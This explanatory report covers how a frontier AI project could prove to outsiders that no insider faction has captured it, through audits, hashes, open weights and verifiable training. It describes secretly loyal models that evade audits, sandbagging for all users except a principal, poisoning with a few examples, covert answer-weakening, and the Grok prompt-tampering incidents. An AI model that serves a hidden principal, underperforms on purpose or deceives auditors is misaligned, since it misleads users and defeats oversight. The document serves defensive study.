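# How a frontier AI project can prove to outsiders that insiders have not captured it

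## What insider capture is and what outsiders would need to see

A frontier AI project is a company or government programme that trains AI models at the limit of what current methods allow. Only a few such projects exist, and a small number of people run each one. Insider capture happens when a faction inside the project secretly and without authority redirects the AI, or its use, to the faction's own ends. The faction can be one engineer, the chief executive or the entire leadership team.

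Customers, regulators, legislators and the public see very little of how a project trains and runs its models, so they mostly have to take the project's word for it. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, told companies that a model provider's assurances do not relieve them of responsibility for what a model does on their behalf. A project that wants outsiders' trust therefore has to offer evidence they can check.

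Security engineers would call capture a failure of integrity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as a system's freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. It distinguishes this from confidentiality, which concerns who can see a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), its data and its users' messages. A lab can fully protect its weights from theft and still have an employee secretly alter them, and it can publish its weights, ending their confidentiality, without any loss of integrity. Banerjee writes elsewhere that the security field has a serious framework for theft but nothing comparable for tampering.

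### Three routes to capture

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways one person or a small group might use AI to seize a state. They considered systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking.

One route to capture is to openly replace a project's staff with AI systems that are loyal to its leaders. In the study's example, a company builds an AI to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management answers that these would hurt productivity. Nothing has been hidden, but the company now has a workforce that will carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal. One such order might be to make the next generation of models serve the chief executive.

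That next generation would have a secret loyalty, which is the second route. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, its principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Public scrutiny and market pressure can perhaps deal with a loyalty that a company writes into its published rules, but not with one that nobody discloses. Even a visible tilt can be hard to interpret, as when xAI's Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing, because the work took so much skilled labour. It expected the automation of AI research to remove that obstacle. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges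 Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes small test models that researchers have since built with narrow loyalties, which evaded black-box audits.

Exclusive access means that a few people get private use of a system that is stronger than anyone else's or lacks the usual restrictions. It doesn't require tampering with any model. Forethought imagines a chief executive who demands unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state who demands it, citing national security. At the time of the study, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, so outsiders might not learn that the stronger system existed.

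Ruling out one route does not rule out capture, because one route can lead to another. Openly obedient AI workers can build secretly loyal successors, with fewer people in a position to object. Leaders with exclusive access to the best research models may be able to hide a model's loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. A secretly loyal model can also underperform for everyone except its principal. This gives the principal exclusive access to its full abilities and causes outside tests to underestimate them.

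### Why executives are the hard case

Ordinary security relies on someone senior to the culprit wanting to catch them, which fails when the culprit is an executive. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, can justify unusual access as a business need and may influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road, and an auditor of AI models has to worry that a model will likewise behave well in tests and badly in use.

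The two studies rank the threats differently. Forethought puts senior executives first and wants security that holds even against them. Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, though they single out executives for particular scrutiny. They also worry about junior engineers, who have direct access to the training data and the weights but attract far less attention than a chief executive. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that their current security cannot stop sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

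Forethought concedes that a leader bent on seizing power could remove many of the checks on themselves. It replies that some checks are in contracts and laws that no executive can change alone, and that many people would seize power only if they happened to get an easy chance. Before anyone knows who will get that chance, nearly everyone gains from preventing it, including most powerful people, so most leaders have a reason to agree to checks.

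### How capture compares with misaligned AI

Some people who take AI risk seriously think insider capture is the wrong thing to worry about because they see misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, as the larger danger. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, partly supports this view. It ranks AI takeover first and advises most readers to keep power concentration in mind but not yet work on it directly.

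A commenter under *AI-enabled coups*, the post that announced the Forethought study, made a much stronger version of this argument. Suppose an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future, while a human takeover destroys a tenth of it and prevents an AI takeover by ending the race between developers. Shifting probability to human takeover then loses a tenth of the future's value on all the probability shifted, but saves the full value on whatever share came from AI takeover. If the shifted probability comes proportionally from all the other outcomes, the shift is a net gain when AI takeover is more than 10% likely, and preventing coups could do harm.

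One objection is to the word "evenly". Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust that AI when few humans can keep it in check. If the AI then hands the power back to that person, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. So a successful human takeover mostly replaces futures in which nobody takes over. A failed attempt may be even worse, because the plotter has trained models to deceive auditors and rushed them into service. The one-tenth figure is also open to dispute. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that a person who decides to seize power is probably less moral than average, but grants that if an AI seizes power, its makers probably failed to align it.

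AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* reports that its team's guesses at the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator, given no AI takeover, range from 2% to 20%. A tenfold spread among colleagues suggests how little anyone knows. This disagreement matters less for the question of proof, because model audits, secure weights and records of who changed what guard against both a scheming model and a scheming executive. Guarding against one threat conflicts most clearly with guarding against the other when it comes to merging all development into one project, which might calm the race but would also give a single faction far more to capture.

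In May 2026 Banerjee went further and argued that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, for five reasons:

- The procedure that installs a loyalty may bring a means of detection with it, because defenders can study its traces. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, possible but not necessarily likely.
- An attacker will probably need an AI researcher's help and will have to ask for it in something close to plain language. Defenders can watch what people ask for, which is easier than following what a superhuman system does.
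- Loyalties are uncorrelated across companies. If one developer's model serves a particular person, its rivals' models probably do not, so a buyer can have them check one another.
- Catching a culprit removes the culprit, who can lose both job and access. Catching one misaligned model does not stop the next training run from producing another.
- The list of plausible principals is short: roughly 25 with high priority, or 500 to 2,000 counting all the insiders with access to training infrastructure.

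*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes a sixth advantage, which is that an attacker has to give a model one particular goal and be confident that the model has adopted it. If alignment is very hard, capture by this route is hard too. But the same essay also raises what is probably the strongest objection to the optimistic view, which is that an attacker is intelligent and can learn how the defences work and adapt to them, while an accident of training cannot. Banerjee's cross-checking also needs rivals of similar strength, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of the rest.

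Most of these advantages belong to a defender who can read the logs, inspect the model and dismiss the culprit. If the culprit runs the company, the people with those powers may report to the culprit. Outsiders have none of these powers unless the project or the law grants them.

### The five claims

What would a project have to show? Five things, and evidence for one of them can leave the others wide open.

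| Claim | What has to be true | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The project trained the model only as it declared. | Someone adds an undeclared batch of data to the run. |
| Content | The declared data and methods put no secret loyalty into the model. | The declared data carry a loyalty that reviewers miss. |
| Serving | The model in use is the one that examiners saw. | Customers' requests go to a different set of weights. |
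| Use | No faction has private use of a stronger or less restricted model. | Three executives keep an unmonitored model for themselves. |
| Control | No small group can change any of this unseen. | One administrator can replace the model and edit the record. |

Secret loyalty can enter when the training, content or serving claim fails. Exclusive access makes the use claim false and can leave no trace in the public model. Open loyalty may appear in a company's published rules. It is most dangerous where the control claim fails, because obedient AI workers will then make changes that no human colleague sees.

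The claims also differ in how long they stay true. If a project trained a particular model as declared, that will always be true of that model. The serving and use claims can become false overnight, so a check in March is weak evidence about April. The control claim has to cover the gaps between checks, and it is hard to prove because it concerns what people could do, whether or not they have done it.

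Each claim needs a prover, here the project, and a verifier who can check the claim without having to trust the prover. The verifier doesn't always have to be the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes giving most evidence about insider defences to regulators in confidence, because the details could help a malicious insider. Forethought wants sensitive information to go to several bodies at once, including employees, officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. The auditors would see enough to confirm that any redactions are appropriate. Everyone else then has to trust those bodies, which is still better than having to trust a project that insiders may have captured.

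### When evidence counts

Evidence supports the claim that a project is clean only if a clean project is more likely to produce it than a captured one. Clean and captured projects would both sign a public pledge, so a signature should not change a reader's mind. Statisticians make this comparison with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the project is captured divided by its probability if the project is clean. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't favor either possibility, and a ratio closer to 0 means stronger evidence that the project is clean.

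Take an observer who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a faction has put a secret loyalty into a model. (The 5% is for illustration only.) An audit catches 30% of such loyalties and never raises a false alarm. It finds nothing. A captured project had a 70% chance of that result and a clean one was certain of it, so the chance of capture is now

(0.05 × 0.70) ÷ (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.036, or about 3.6%.

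The observer has learned only a little. If the audit caught 99% of loyalties, the chance of missing one would fall from 0.70 to 0.01, and the probability of a loyalty despite the clean audit would be about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. The auditors would report that they found nothing in both cases, so nobody can judge how strong this evidence is without knowing the catch rate.

Repeating a weak audit helps only if the audits fail independently. Two independent audits that each catch 30% would bring the figure down to about 2.5%. If both miss the same things, the figure stays at 3.6%. A catch rate measured on test models may also overstate how well the audit works, since a real faction may know which tests are coming.

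Missing proof of one claim can also weaken the evidence for another. If half of all captured projects would show the auditors a clean model and run another one, a captured project would pass the 99% audit about half the time. A clean result would then lower the 5% probability of capture only to about 2.6%. Without proof of the serving claim, an audit that had cut the risk nearly a hundredfold now roughly halves it, even though the auditors have done nothing wrong.

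A project's refusal to admit inspectors is strong evidence of capture if clean projects nearly always let them in, but weak evidence if clean projects often turn them away for security reasons.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures and logs

Four tools from cryptography let outsiders tell whether a file or a record has changed. The basic one is the hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file of any size. Capitalizing a single letter produces a very different hash. With the common hash function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from the hash to an unknown file of weights.

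Suppose a project finishes training on 1 March and publishes the hash of its weights. It has made a commitment: it has fixed the contents of the file on that date without revealing them. In June it gives auditors a file. They calculate the hash themselves, and if it matches the published one, they have the file from 1 March down to the last digit. (A commitment to something guessable, such as a yes or a no, needs a secret random string mixed in, or anyone could hash both answers and compare.)

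The auditors then write a report that includes the hash and sign it digitally with a private key that only they hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature shows that the holder of the private key approved this exact text, but not that the text is true. An executive who gets hold of a company's signing key can also sign for the company.

An append-only log keeps such records in order. In a simple version, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later deletes the record of a change made in April, the hashes from May onward no longer match, and anyone who kept a recent hash can detect the deletion. But if every copy is on the company's servers, a faction that controls those servers can rewrite the log from April and recalculate the later hashes. Outsiders therefore have to keep their own copies and compare them with each other, in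 case the company shows different logs to different people.

Several sources already recommend ways to detect tampering with a model or its data. *Development-time threats*, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, advises developers to record fingerprints of approved weights after training, and Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* suggests using signatures that reveal tampering with data sources. Forethought proposes storing the fingerprint in several safe places and checking it regularly. Banerjee and Aarne think the most promising defence against a swapped model is to sign checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at each stage of its development. Banerjee adds that developers should keep checking the weights in use against a reference hash.

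All of these tools detect changes made to the file after a certain date, but they can't show whether it was clean on that date. If a faction made the model loyal to it in February, it can publish a correct hash on 1 March, and every later check will pass even though customers are getting the captured model.

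## Publishing the weights, the data and the prompts

A hash lets outsiders recognise a file they have never opened. A project can also show them the instructions it gives its model, the weights, or even the data and code used to produce the weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) divides today's models into three types: closed models, which people reach only through a company's interface; open-weight models, which anyone can download; and open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and recipe. A company can also publish the instructions for a closed model, which makes four levels of openness in all.

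| What outsiders get | Training | Content | Serving | Use | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An interface | On trust | They can test behaviour | On trust | On trust | On trust |
| Prompts and behaviour documents as well | On trust | They can also read the stated instructions | On trust, though a mismatch may come to light | On trust | On trust |
| The weights | On trust | They can examine the model itself | Certain for copies they run, on trust for a hosted service | On trust | Insiders cannot alter downloaded copies; the rest is on trust |
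| The weights, data and code | They can retrain and compare roughly | They can also search the data | As for weights | On trust | As for weights |

The use column never changes, because even publishing everything about one model reveals nothing to outsiders about a second model that the company has kept for itself.

### Access through an interface

People who use a closed model send text to the company's servers and get text back. They can see how the model behaves in the cases they try, but they cannot be sure that the company is running the same weights as it did yesterday, or that nothing changed the model's answer before it reached them.

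When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it published a 319-page system card describing the model's tests and risks. In one paragraph, the company disclosed that it would weaken the model's answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic soon apologised and said it would make the limits visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

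This was company policy, and Anthropic disclosed it. But the critics learned of it from the system card, not from the model's answers. Someone who sent 1,000 requests typical of ordinary traffic would have had about a 26% chance of triggering the limit at least once, and would then have had to recognise that the answer was deliberately weak. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out of the system card, the practice might have lasted a long time.

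### Published prompts and the Grok incidents

A system prompt is text that a company places ahead of a conversation to tell the model how to behave. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes at greater length how a company wants its models to act. Outsiders can hold the company to such a document, but a captured project could easily publish one too, just as it could easily sign a pledge.

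The fullest evidence on the value of publishing prompts comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, people on the social network X asked the chatbot who spread the most disinformation there and what instructions it had for answering. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) described, Grok named Musk as a notable contender and revealed an instruction to ignore all sources claiming that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation.

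Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that an employee who had come from OpenAI had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He said that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was never involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He thought the episode showed the value of letting users see the prompts. Euronews's fact-checkers confirmed that the instruction was gone. Outsiders could therefore verify that the instruction had existed and that xAI had removed it, but they had to rely on Babuschkin's account of who wrote it and why.

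The next change was much more conspicuous. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, showed it a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true. The reply was about attacks on white farmers. Chatbot answers normally vary, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had hard-coded the response.

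xAI's explanation came nearly two days after the change. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee and acknowledged that its code review had been no obstacle. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. Newsday (2025), which reported all this, also quoted Golbeck's guess that the culprit had made a mistake, so that the answer came up far more often than intended. If she was right, outsiders caught this change because someone had botched it.

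The published prompts soon proved useful but incomplete. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Czopek (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, could read it in the public version. Late on 7 July, an update to a different part of the code brought old instructions back into use on X for 16 hours, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

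xAI tested the instructions one by one and blamed three passages, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted. One of them told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. But that line did not appear anywhere in the history of prompts that xAI had published, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. The public had been reading an incomplete record, and it learned this only because the company quoted the missing line.

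Willison noted that xAI updated the public collection by hand and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically. Automatic publishing would prevent accidental omissions but would do less against a faction that controlled the publishing system, since the faction could publish one prompt and run another. The same month, a congressional task force asked xAI which of the checks it had promised in May were in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, from Senator Hickenlooper's office).

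Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes buying a $22.50 subscription and reproducing the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported and requested a one-word answer. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel".

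The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides. Grok recited its system prompt on request. The prompt did not mention Musk, and it included an instruction to find sources representing all parties for controversial questions.

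Willison's best guess was that Grok had learned that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and so used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, thought Grok was probably treating questions addressed to "you" as questions about xAI or Musk. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It published its prompt changes, so Willison (2025) and others could read exactly what it had changed.

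The visible prompt made it much less likely that a written order to consult Musk explained the behavior. It could not show whether training had produced the behavior by accident or by design, because the prompt would look the same in both cases. The repair could not settle this either, because xAI had changed the instructions, and a tendency in the weights could have survived that change.

### What open weights prove

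Anyone who downloads a model's weights can hash the file, check that others have the same one, and run it with any prompt or none. They then know which model is answering, which settles the serving claim for their own copy. Insiders at the developer cannot change that copy, and if they replace the public file, anyone who kept the old hash can detect the replacement.

Open weights also make an audit repeatable. People who wanted to study Grok's searches after 15 July 2025 had to use a service with new instructions. With a downloaded model, two teams can examine the same file years apart without the developer's permission, and they can study its internal activity as well as its answers.

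Outsiders who have the weights still cannot tell where a behaviour came from. A model's liking for one politician might reflect the text of the web, the tastes of the people who graded its answers, or a faction's work, and the weights contain no record of which. Donaghy and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models only partly disclose their data and methods, so users cannot know what preferences training introduced. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases. None includes the information about training data that is asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

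Many customers also never run the published weights themselves, because the largest models need expensive hardware. They rent access from a hosting company, which could run altered weights or add its own prompt. A customer can put the same questions to the service and to a downloaded copy. This would expose crude substitutions, but not ones that affect only rare requests. Hardware attestation is an attempt to detect those too.

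Publication ends the insiders' control over old copies of the model but not over the next version. Being able to keep the old file gives little protection to a customer who installs every update automatically.

### Adding the data and the code

A few developers publish nearly everything. They include the Allen Institute for AI with OLMo, a Swiss public consortium with Apertus, and the open research project Marin. Outsiders can search the training data for a suspected principal's name, read the code that filtered the data, and ask why a particular source was included.

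Someone with enough computing power can also follow the recipe, but will get a slightly different model. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Large training runs add billions of numbers in orders that depend on the hardware, and the small differences build up. An outsider who retrains the model and gets a different hash therefore cannot tell whether rounding or tampering caused the difference.

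Even a close match between the retrained model and the published one doesn't show that the published data is complete. Donaghy and colleagues note that a handful of training examples can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. If the published data is genuine but omits the batch containing those examples, the retrained model could behave almost exactly like the published one and lack only the backdoor. To remove this uncertainty, Donaghy and colleagues built Open-1B, a small model whose training steps outsiders can reproduce exactly.

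### Would many eyes find a hidden loyalty?

The usual argument for openness comes from software. Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Applied to models, the argument is that a company can influence the auditors it hires but not thousands of strangers, and only one of those strangers has to find a problem.

The arithmetic can be impressive. Suppose 10,000 people test a model independently, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of running into its secret loyalty. The chance that at least one of them does is

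1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

With 50,000 testers, the chance that at least one runs into the loyalty is over 99%. But, as with repeated audits, this holds only if the testers do not all miss the same things. If the loyalty appears only in work that the public never gives the model, such as training its successor inside the company, no tester will find it. A tester who does run into it also has to realise that the answer is more than an ordinary mistake.

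Experience with open-source software gives mixed support for publishing as a safeguard. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why logins were taking about half a second too long and found a backdoor that a trusted maintainer had planted in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Openness let Freund trace the cause and publish the proof, but he had started looking by luck. Part of the malicious code was also missing from the public source repository and present only in the packages that people installed, much as the instruction blamed in the Grok case was missing from Grok's published prompts. Weights and training data are harder still to inspect. Nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code, and published training data are too large to read. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 7,600 years without sleep to read a trillion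 words.

There is no publicly known case in which public scrutiny of an open-weight model exposed a deliberate secret loyalty. The nearest example is probably the tendency of Chinese open-weight models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Users noticed this quickly, but its source was not secret, because China's rules openly require AI services to respect official values. People discovered Grok's troubles in a closed product, without needing the weights, through odd answers, visible searches and a prompt that the model would recite.

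No case is publicly known, but the record would look roughly the same if there were a few narrow secret loyalties, because scrutiny may not usually find them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* notes that the experimental loyalties that evaded black-box audits were in open-weight models. The lack of a known case is stronger evidence against a broad loyalty that affects a model's answers to everybody.

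Studies of political slant show what outsiders can do when they know which subjects to test. Donaghy et al. cite four studies of ideological bias in models: Gurgurov et al. (2025), Qiu et al. (2026), Pan and Xu (2026), and Jensen et al. (2026). Researchers can put the same political questions to several models, vary the wording and compare the answers. But Donaghy et al. warn that some preferences are difficult or impossible to detect until someone examines the specific subject involved. For example, a model could be even-handed about taxes and immigration and still favour its maker's chief executive in a boardroom dispute.

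A slant measured in a model is also weak evidence of capture. Models learn from human writing and human ratings, and nearly any mixture of these will produce some slant. To attribute it to a faction, investigators would need to know who chose the data, who approved the choice and what they were trying to achieve. They can't learn this from the weights, however many people examine them.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

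Open-weight models, which outsiders can examine most thoroughly, are slightly weaker than the strongest closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of leading models on 3 December 2026 and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model from 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

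Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Mozilla put the gap at about four months in September. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. These groups used different tests and models, so their figures do not show that the gap is steadily narrowing.

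All of them compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so insiders' lead over what the public can download could be longer than three months. A short public lag still leaves everyone else less far behind if a faction keeps a model to itself, but how much this helps depends on how strong the private model is, which outsiders cannot see.

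### Delayed release, deposits and selected researchers

A company that will not publish its best weights today could publish a hash of them at launch and release the weights for outsiders to audit after, say, a year. If open-weight models continued to trail the best closed models by about three months, rivals would have released something comparable nine months earlier, or five to six months earlier in cybersecurity, so the old weights would add fairly little to what anyone could already download.

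Customers could check whether the service runs the released weights by saving some of their conversations and rerunning them on those weights. They would also need the system prompts and would have to allow for the randomness in a model's answers. A good match would support the claim that the released weights produced the answers in those conversations, but a different model served to a few selected customers could still go unnoticed.

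Publication after a year's delay is a stronger deterrent to an engineer who expects to still have a career to protect than to a faction that expects to be in power by then. The delay also leaves customers using an unexamined model for that year, and the faction may use its influence to cancel the release.

The company can deposit a copy of the weights with an independent custodian, who checks its hash against the public one and keeps it safe. If a court or regulator later has questions about the model, the company cannot destroy the evidence or quietly supply a cleaned-up version. The deposit agreement can also set conditions under which the weights will be audited or published without the company's further consent.

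The custodian, however, becomes another target for thieves and another body that a faction might capture. The company could encrypt the file and divide the key among five organisations so that any three can open it. But nobody could tell whether the encrypted file contained the real weights until three keyholders opened it, so they would have to do this from time to time, in a secure place, and run the contents. This would show that the deposit was a working model with the promised hash, but not that customers were using the same model, which would need separate proof.

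A company can also give selected researchers the weights, or deeper access than customers get, under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers can then run tests that are impossible through the ordinary interface, while the weights stay private. Everyone else has to rely on the researchers' competence and their freedom to publish bad news. If the company picks the researchers, it may pick friendly ones, and a captured company has a strong reason to do so. The company also knows when they are testing, so it could show them a different model from the one it sells. Willison tested the product that ordinary customers got, using a subscription that anyone could buy. Selected researchers should also keep some anonymous accounts and check whether the model they were shown gives the same answers as the one customers use.

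## Proving that a model came from the declared training run

Publishing a model's weights, data and code does not prove that the data and code produced the weights. To prove that, someone has to check the training itself. This is possible in principle because training is a long series of small calculations, and anyone with the inputs to one of them can repeat it.

A model's weights start out as random numbers. At each training step, computers take a batch of examples, calculate how each weight should change for the model to predict them better (the gradient), and adjust all the weights slightly. The result depends on the old weights, the batch, the code and its settings, any random numbers the code draws, and running averages carried over from earlier steps. In a replay check, a verifier who has all of these runs the step again and compares the new weights with the ones the project recorded.

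### Committing to a run

A replay check is worth something only if the project has fixed its account of the run before it learns which parts the verifier will look at. A typical procedure is:

1. Before training, the project publishes hashes of its code, its settings, the starting weights and the data. It also commits to a seed, a number from which the code derives all its random choices, including the order of the data.
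2. During training, the project saves checkpoints and adds the hash of each one to an append-only log.
3. Once the hashes are in the log, the verifier picks stretches of the run at random.
4. For each stretch, the project hands over the checkpoint at its start and the examples it used. The verifier checks them against the hashes, repeats the steps and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

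If a project knew in advance which stretches of training the verifier would check, it could run only those as declared. The seed must be set before training because it isn't hard to invent a false history for finished weights if the project can choose the starting point and data order afterwards. The last checkpoint must also have the same hash as the released model, or the record might belong to a different model.

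A Merkle tree lets a verifier check that one document is in the dataset without seeing the rest. With a single hash of the entire dataset, the verifier would need all of the data. To build the tree, the project hashes each document, hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash is left, which it publishes. For a dataset of 332 million documents, the size of Open-1B's, the project could prove that a document is included by revealing it and 29 hashes.

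### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Hengrui Jia and colleagues described a training record of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). It contains the model's state at successive points in training, the data used to reach each state, signatures of that data, and the training settings. It was meant to settle disputes over who owns a model, since a thief has the finished weights but not their history. The method therefore only had to defeat cheats who use less computing power than honest training would take. A faction inside an AI company has the company's own computers and may not need to save computing power.

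*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof-of-training-data", which is meant to show a verifier which data produced a set of weights, even if the trainer can spend more than the original run cost. The trainer hands over a transcript containing the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier retrains a few segments of the run and checks every segment with tests that take less compute.

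One of the cheaper tests relies on a quirk of training, which is that models briefly overfit to text they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measured this as

memorisation of a text = average loss on unseen texts − loss on that text,

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, memorisation jumped at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained the text, and then faded. If a trainer claims to have used certain texts in segment 40 and they show no jump at checkpoint 40, the claim is probably false. All this can cost as little as 1.3% of the computing power of the original run.

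The memorisation test is much better at catching declared data that a project left out of training than undeclared data that it added. A jump in memorisation shows that the model saw the declared text, but Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that it could have seen other text too. Retraining the right segment might expose the addition, but the verifier can retrain only a few segments. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in just a few data points.

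That may be all a faction needs. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of examples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as models grow, a result cited by Liu and Sharma and by Donaghy and colleagues. In a larger run, the poisoned examples that a verifier has to find therefore make up a smaller fraction of the training data.

### Why honest replays disagree

Retraining also runs into the rounding problem that keeps outsiders from reproducing an open model exactly. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they still round and they add in different orders, so an honest replay usually gives slightly different weights.

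A verifier that accepts small differences needs a limit on how large they can be. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) set this limit by experiment in *OVIG*, for the case where a customer pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. They ran the declared training on different GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), measured how far the gradients differed, and rejected any later replay that differed by more. With training settings held fixed, this wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, and the checks added 14.3% in computing overhead.

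But OVIG aims to catch only deviations that push the gradients past the limit. It also relies on most members of a committee being honest and on cheating providers forfeiting a deposit, a penalty that would hardly deter a faction trying to seize power.

The alternative is to eliminate the differences between results from the trainer's GPUs and the auditor's. In *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed how to do this. The auditor repeats the whole run. If the final weights differ, the two sides compare their records at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on until they find the first disputed step. This would take 17 comparisons in a run of 80,957 steps, the length of Open-1B's.

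### Open-1B and its shared audit

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn made replays match exactly, even on different kinds of hardware. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every chip. It fixes how chips round a multiplication followed by an addition, and it sets extremely small numbers to zero everywhere because Apple's chips do so by default. Each random number depends only on the seed and a position in a sequence, and the order of the data does not depend on how many machines take part. An ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple laptop should therefore produce the same weights, bit for bit.

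The team used this software to train Open-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens (word fragments). The run took 29.5 days on 48 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The team compared the hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that the restarts had worked.

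Supporting exact replay made training much slower. Gensyn's software ran about five times slower than optimised training on the same number of chips without hashing and, based on the published speeds, nearly seven times slower with a hash at every step. Partly for this reason, Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as much data as the comparable OLMo 2 1B. It averages 50 on a set of ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

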